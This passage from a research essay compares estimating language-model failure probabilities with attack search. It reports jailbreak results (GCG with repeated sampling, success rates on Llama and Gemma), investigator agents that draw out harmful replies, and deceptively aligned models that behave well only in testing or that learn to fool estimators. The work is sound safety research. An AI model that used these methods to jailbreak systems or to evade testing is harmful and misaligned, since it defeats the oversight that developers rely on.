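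Even if the distribution stays the same, the tail may not follow the fitted line beyond the measured data. For Gaussian scores the line bends further out, so extending it straight gives forecasts that are too high. This may be one reason Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. Fitting the line to ten points also leaves its slope uncertain. In the example with two measured rows, an error of up to 30% in the slope could put the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 anywhere between about 0.5% and 4%, instead of at 1.7%.

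SABER's main test extends the number of tries tenfold, and Jones and colleagues' tests of the highest query risk extend the number of prompts at most 900-fold, from 100 to 90,000. A day of ChatGPT's traffic is about 2.5 million times as large as a test set of 1,000 prompts. Over such a range, a kind of failure absent from the test set could produce most of the harm. For example, Hilton's model that misbehaves in 2032 would have an ordinary tail on today's prompts.

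## Probability estimation compared with attack search

A tester who writes a convincing document from 2032 would see Hilton's model fail on the first try. Attack search can find failures like this one that random sampling would almost never find, and a single failing input proves that the failure exists.

### What each result proves

Most attack searches run the model on an input, score how close it came to failing, change the input, and repeat until the model fails or the budget runs out. Some use the gradient of the score to choose the changes, which requires the model's weights. Others make random changes and keep the best result, or have a second language model rewrite the prompt.

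Anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the model on the same input, regardless of how the search found it. But one success doesn't show how many other inputs cause failures, or whether an ordinary user would ever send this one. A failed search proves much less, because failures may exist that the search was too weak to find. Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to resist one search method generally gives it little protection against others.

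Failed attacks can still give an upper bound on an attack's probability of success if the attempts are independent. Suppose a red team, a group that looks for failures before release, runs a randomised attack 1,000 times from fresh starting points without success. By the rule of three, the attack succeeds in fewer than 0.3% of runs, with 95% confidence. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes treating a red team as a random process that produces inputs, and estimating the probability that it finds a failure even if it has not yet found one. Either estimate applies only to the process studied, so it would not cover the same attack with ten times as many steps per run.

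| | Attack search | Probability estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Can this search make the model fail? | How often does the model fail on this distribution? |
| Positive result | Proves that a failure exists | Measures the risk, if the estimator is accurate |
| Zero or very low result | This search found nothing | The risk is low on this distribution, if the estimator missed no failing region |
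| Access needed | Replies alone, or weights for gradients | Replies alone for naive sampling and some forms of splitting; token probabilities, activations or weights for most other methods |
| Cost | Stops at the first success, but a failed search uses its whole budget | About 100/p draws for naive sampling; hundreds to many millions of model runs for faster methods |
| Blind spots | How common failures are; failures this search can't reach | Failures the samples never reach; inputs with negligible probability under the distribution |

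### Inputs chosen by an attacker

The main objection to estimating probabilities at all is that an attacker may find failing inputs whose total probability is negligible or zero. Webb and colleagues concede this. They recommend their method for cases where inputs arise by chance, or where it is unrealistic to expect a network with no failing inputs nearby.

A low estimate still gives some protection if deployment doesn't differ too much from the test, as in the earlier case of a thousandfold shift. Let f(x) be the probability of input x in testing and g(x) its probability in deployment. If g(x) is never more than R times f(x), then

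P(failure in deployment) = Σ g(x) ≤ R × Σ f(x) = R × p,

where both sums run over the failing inputs and p is the failure probability in testing. The bound needs no assumption about the model or about where its failures lie.

An attacker who always sends the same string x gives it a probability of 1, so R is at least 1/f(x). If x has 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 and the test distribution makes all such strings equally likely, then f(x) is 50,000⁻²⁰, or about 10⁻⁹⁴. Ruling out the attack requires an estimate of the failure probability below that value. But a single failing string would make the failure probability at least 10⁻⁹⁴, so reliably establishing a smaller value would prove that no string fails, which amounts to formal verification.

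Sampling tokens uniformly puts nearly all the probability on gibberish. If a language model generates the test prompts instead, and gives each token of a fluent attack a typical probability of 1/20, the whole attack has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶. This is much higher than under uniform sampling, but still 17 orders of magnitude below the rarest events in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. Using a language model also makes gibberish attacks, which gradient searches often produce, less likely to be sampled.

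### Widening the test distribution

One reply is to widen the test distribution, as Hilton suggested for the 2032 model. Wu and Hilton want it "wide enough" to give every possible deployment input some probability. They are thinking of a deceptively aligned model, which behaves well only while it believes it is in training. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* offers some rough ideas for building such a distribution. Testers could add noise to the training data, or have other AI systems modify training inputs or invent new ones. Any such procedure turns random numbers into inputs, so it defines a distribution.

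The logic is sound because the R-fold bound holds for any test distribution, but it is hard to get an estimate reliable enough to multiply by 10²⁶. Existing methods are often wrong by a factor of ten or more even for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, where researchers can check them. Nobody can check an estimate of 10⁻²⁶ by sampling, and an estimator that misses one failing region could be wrong by any factor.

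With a broad distribution, a harmless model can also fail by accident. Given nearly random text, it might suggest something catastrophic once in 10¹⁵ inputs. Wu and Hilton therefore ask for a definition of catastrophe so strict that a model could not meet it by accident. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects a deceptive model to cause catastrophes far more often than a harmless one, because it sometimes does so deliberately, so even a rough estimate could distinguish them. This works only if the judge wrongly flags outputs as catastrophic less often than the deceptive model causes catastrophes.

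ARC also acknowledges that a wider distribution won't catch every failure. A deceptive model could misbehave only on an input that the testers can't produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it predicts someone will solve later. ARC hopes to handle such cases with estimates that use all the information the model has about its future inputs, but it has no method for this yet.

For these reasons, a broad distribution is more promising for detecting a hidden failure than for limiting what an attacker can do. A narrower distribution made from attack programs gives a more useful bound for the latter. Suppose the test distribution picks one of 100 randomised attack programs with equal probability and runs it once. An attacker who uses any one of these programs has R = 100, and N independent runs raise the risk at most N-fold. If p is 10⁻⁹, the probability that at least one of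 10,000 runs succeeds is at most 100 × 10⁻⁹ × 10,000 = 10⁻³. The bound does not apply to an attacker who uses a program outside the mixture, just as a new attack can succeed where a red team's search failed.

### Rare accidents and easy attacks

Suppose a machine has ten sensors and fails if at least five of them give wrong readings. Each sensor is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, so the probability that the machine fails by accident is 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. If the machine instead has 20 sensors and fails when at least ten are wrong, the probability is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Doubling the number of sensors makes accidental failure 14 million times rarer, but a saboteur only has to tamper with ten sensors instead of five.

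Large-deviations theory, which studies how fast such probabilities shrink, gives the general pattern. With n sensors, the probability that a share a of them is wrong falls roughly as e^(−nI), where

I = a ln(a/q) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − q))

and q is the error rate of one sensor. Here a is 0.5 and q is 0.01, so I is about 1.6. Each extra sensor makes an accident about five times rarer and gives the saboteur half a sensor more to tamper with. The accident probability falls exponentially while the saboteur's work grows linearly.

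A related result holds for any model and any distribution. If an attacker's inputs always fail, the relative entropy between the attacker's distribution g and the test distribution f is at least ln(1/p), where p is the probability of failure under f. This relative entropy is the average of ln[g(x)/f(x)] over the attacker's inputs. The minimum is 13.8 for p = 10⁻⁶ and 27.6 for p = 10⁻¹², so it only doubles when failures become a million times rarer.

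For Gaussian noise and a flat boundary, the distance an attacker has to cover grows slowly as failures become rarer. A boundary five standard deviations from the image gives a failure probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and one ten standard deviations away gives 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. Failures are more than 10¹⁶ times rarer in the second case, but the attacker only has to change the image twice as much.

But ln(1/p) measures how special the attacker's inputs must be, not how much work it takes to find them. The work grows roughly in line with ln(1/p) when the attacker can make progress in small steps, as with separate sensors or a smooth score whose gradient points towards failure. With the hash function described earlier, an almost correct text gives no clue to the right one, so the work grows in proportion to 1/p. An attack can also be easier than the sensor example suggests. If one radio jammer disables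 every sensor at once, adding more sensors doesn't hinder the saboteur.

Lowering a model's failure probability from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ cuts accidents a thousandfold but may make attacks only slightly harder. Finding out how much harder requires attacking the model or measuring the distance to its nearest failure.

### Estimating the distance to the nearest failure

An attack gives an upper bound on the distance from an image to the nearest failing image, since the attack may have missed a closer one. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, objected that this bound depends on the strength of the attack as well as the weakness of the network. Their score, CLEVER, estimates a lower bound without an attack.

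It starts from a theorem. Let z_c be the logit of the correct class and z_j that of a rival, and let L_j be the fastest rate at which the gap z_c − z_j can change anywhere in a ball around the image. No change smaller than

min over j of (z_c − z_j) / L_j

can alter the label, as long as it stays inside the ball. If the correct logit leads by 2.1 and the gap can shrink by at most 30 per unit of distance, for example, the nearest failing image is at least 0.07 away.

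L_j, the size of the largest gradient in the ball, is hard to find. CLEVER computes gradients at random points, fits an extreme-value distribution to the largest ones, and uses the fit to estimate the maximum. Weng and colleagues report that the CLEVER score agreed well with the distances that strong attacks found, and that it scaled to large ImageNet networks. Jones and colleagues later used extreme-value statistics to forecast the worst query risk among many prompts.

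The score only estimates the lower bound that the theorem guarantees. Webb and colleagues note that it is often larger than the distance to a known failing image, which is impossible for a true lower bound. They cite a 2018 criticism by Ian Goodfellow, who attributed the overestimates to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are small or useless at most points even though its output changes sharply elsewhere.

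Suppose a network rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels before processing the image. Almost any tiny change then leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero at almost every sampled point. CLEVER's estimate would then imply that nothing in the ball can change the label, even if moving a few pixels to the next level does. Many underestimates of failure probability have the same cause. The samples miss the small region that matters, and the tail fitted to them doesn't correct for the omission. In this case an attack can expose the error, because one failing image within the supposedly safe distance refutes the estimate.

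### Attacks that sample

Many attacks on language models use nearly all their computation to improve a prompt, then test it with a single reply at temperature 0. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, by Tim Beyer, Yan Scholten and colleagues, treats the number of replies as part of the attack. At each of T optimisation steps, the attacker samples n_t replies to the current version of the prompt, then keeps the most harmful reply from all the steps. The attacker chooses T and each n_t to make that reply as harmful as possible with a given amount of computation.

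One step of Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the gradient search that Wu and Hilton adapted for importance sampling, takes as much compute as sampling 92 replies of 256 tokens. For the other four attacks tested, a step is equivalent to between 35 and 392 replies. At a query risk of 1%, 92 replies have a 60% chance of including a harmful one, so another optimisation step is worthwhile only if it improves the prompt a lot. At a query risk of 10⁻⁵, the chance is only 0.09%, and it makes more sense to improve the prompt first.

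Beyer and colleagues ran the five attacks on four open models, using 100 harmful requests and a judge that scores replies from 0 to 1. They counted scores above 0.5 as successes. At equal computation, sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points. It matched the original attacks' results with up to 100 times less computation. Sampling between 100 and 200 replies usually worked best. Sampling only at the end of the search worked about as well as sampling throughout.

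These are the shares of requests on which GCG succeeded after 250 steps:

| Model | One reply | 50 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B with the Circuit Breakers defence | 2% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B trained to refuse even partway through a reply | 4% | 52% |

Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one reply per request but less safe with 50. The last model seems almost as secure as the one with Circuit Breakers until the attacker is allowed more than one reply.

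Optimising the prompt can still elicit harmful replies to more requests than repeated sampling alone. Without any attack, Llama 3.1 gave at least one harmful reply to 46% of the requests in 50 tries and to 65% in 1,000. With prompts optimised by GCG, it did so for 79% in 50 tries. But of the five attacks, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved on their starting prompts. The others succeeded mainly because of good starting templates or repeated sampling.

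Beyer and colleagues also examined how GCG affects query risk, which is the probability that the model complies multiplied by the probability that a compliant reply is harmful. GCG raised the first probability and left the second nearly unchanged. An attack success rate alone would not have revealed this, because it doesn't describe the distribution of replies. The tests covered only models with fewer than ten billion parameters, so the best division of computation may be different for larger ones.

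### Searching with a lower bound on probability

Attack search can also produce a rigorous bound on probability. All possible replies to a prompt form a tree, in which each branch adds a token and the model assigns every branch a probability. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) searches this tree for harmful replies and adds up their probabilities. The sum is a lower bound on the query risk no matter how the search is guided. The method can therefore use unreliable clues, such as internal features linked to harmful replies, because a poor clue only makes the bound weaker.

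The lower bound from a search may be far below the true risk. A typical reply of 100 tokens might have a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, so the search would need to find a hundred million such failing replies to show a risk of 1%. The search does better when replies are short, or when the first few tokens determine that a reply will fail, because the judge can then count every reply that starts with those tokens as a failure.

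A trained proposal can provide a bound without listing replies one by one. If p(y) is the probability of reply y under the original model, and the proposal q produces only harmful replies, then

ln Q ≥ average over q of [ln p(y) − ln q(y)],

where Q is again the query risk. The two sides are equal when q produces harmful replies in the same proportions as the original model. In the earlier example, the original model gave harmful reply A with probability 0.0002 and B with probability 0.0008, for a query risk of 0.001. A proposal that gives A 80% of the time and B 20% yields a bound of about 4.4 × 10⁻⁴, and one with the proportions reversed yields exactly 0.001.

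Such a bound helps an attack search get started. Suppose one prompt has a query risk of 10⁻⁸ and a reworded version has 10⁻⁶. Ten sampled replies to each will almost certainly all be harmless, so counting failures won't show that the rewording raised the risk. With a good proposal, the bound on ln Q rises from about −18 to −14.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, uses this idea to train investigator agents, language models that write prompts to bring out a given behaviour in another model. Its propensity bound, or PRBO, is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's replies match a description in ordinary language. Sarah Schwettmann of Transluce explains in the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* that rare behaviours give reinforcement learning too few rewards to learn from, and that sampling from a separate proposal model makes the reward smoother. According to *3b1b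 Talent*, a page where the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown introduces employers, the agents tested open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families and found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

An earlier version of the agents was even closer to importance sampling. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) trained an investigator to write a prompt x that gets a chosen reply y from the tested model. The training rewarded the investigator for making y likely, writing fluent text and varying its prompts. When the three goals have equal weight, the best investigator samples prompts from p(x | y), the distribution of prompts given that the reply was y. This is the ideal proposal distribution for estimating how often y occurs when the tested model writes both the prompt and the reply.

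The investigator tended to settle on one trick, such as asking the model to repeat the text. An importance sampling estimate from such an investigator would miss every other kind of prompt that produces the reply. Li and colleagues therefore trained it in rounds and penalised prompts like those from earlier rounds, much as Bai and colleagues exclude each failing region before searching for the next. On a set of harmful requests, the investigators succeeded every time against Llama-3.1 8B and 98% of the time against a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Because the investigators were trained to find prompts that succeed, these rates don't indicate how often users would see the behaviour.

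Searching for kinds of prompts instead of single ones can bring us closer to answering that question. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) looks for categories of user queries that make a model violate its intended character, because real users are unlikely to write optimised strings. A category is broad enough to appear in real traffic, so a developer could measure how common it is and how often the model fails on it, then multiply the two. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour found by automated searches, and each could be a starting point for such a measurement.

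### Training a model to fail less often

Instead of adversarial training on the failing inputs that a search finds, a developer could train the model to lower its estimated failure probability. For the replies to one prompt, the two approaches are closely related. The gradient of the query risk with respect to the model's weights is

∇Q = average over q of [w(y) × 1{y is harmful} × ∇ ln p(y)],

where w(y) = p(y)/q(y) is the importance weight. The samples that estimate Q therefore also show how to lower it, by making each harmful reply less likely in proportion to its weight. Wu and Hilton make the same point about inputs: reducing an importance sampling estimate means finding failing inputs and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training.

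The proposal matters because ordinary training rarely produces the failure. At a query risk of 10⁻⁵, only about one in 390 batches of 256 replies contains a harmful one. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) introduces RePULSe, which trains a proposal to keep producing low-reward replies as the main model changes, and uses those replies to make the main model less likely to produce them.

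In 2022, Alexander Robey and colleagues proposed probabilistically robust learning, which trains image classifiers on an objective between average and worst-case performance. While adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst image in the ball, this method tolerates errors on a small share ρ of the ball and minimises the loss on the rest, so it does not sacrifice accuracy for a few extremely unusual images. But finding the worst millionth of the ball by naive sampling would take millions of noisy copies of each image at every training step, so in practice ρ has to be much larger than the probabilities that splitting can measure.

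A developer could train a model to lower its estimated failure probability without first finding an input that fails. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a version in which the red team looks for a Gaussian distribution of inputs with a high estimated failure probability, and the developer trains the model to lower that estimate. The Alignment Research Center compares this family of methods to latent adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to a model's activations instead of its inputs.

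Training could lower the estimate without lowering the probability of failure. In ARC's example of how an estimate can go wrong, one layer of a network computes a random-looking bit from the input, and the next layer recomputes it and checks whether the two bits agree. They always do, but a method that models one layer at a time treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement. If a failure required 30 such agreements, the estimate would be about 10⁻⁹, even though the model would fail every time. Training that rewards low estimates could push a model towards structures like this one.

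Adversarial training has a similar weakness, since a model can learn to resist the attacks used in training and remain vulnerable to others. But an input that makes the model fail is proof of a real failure, whereas a high estimate from activations may result only from the estimator's assumptions. A developer who trains against an estimate can check the result with an attack, or with a second estimator that relies on different assumptions and was not used in training.
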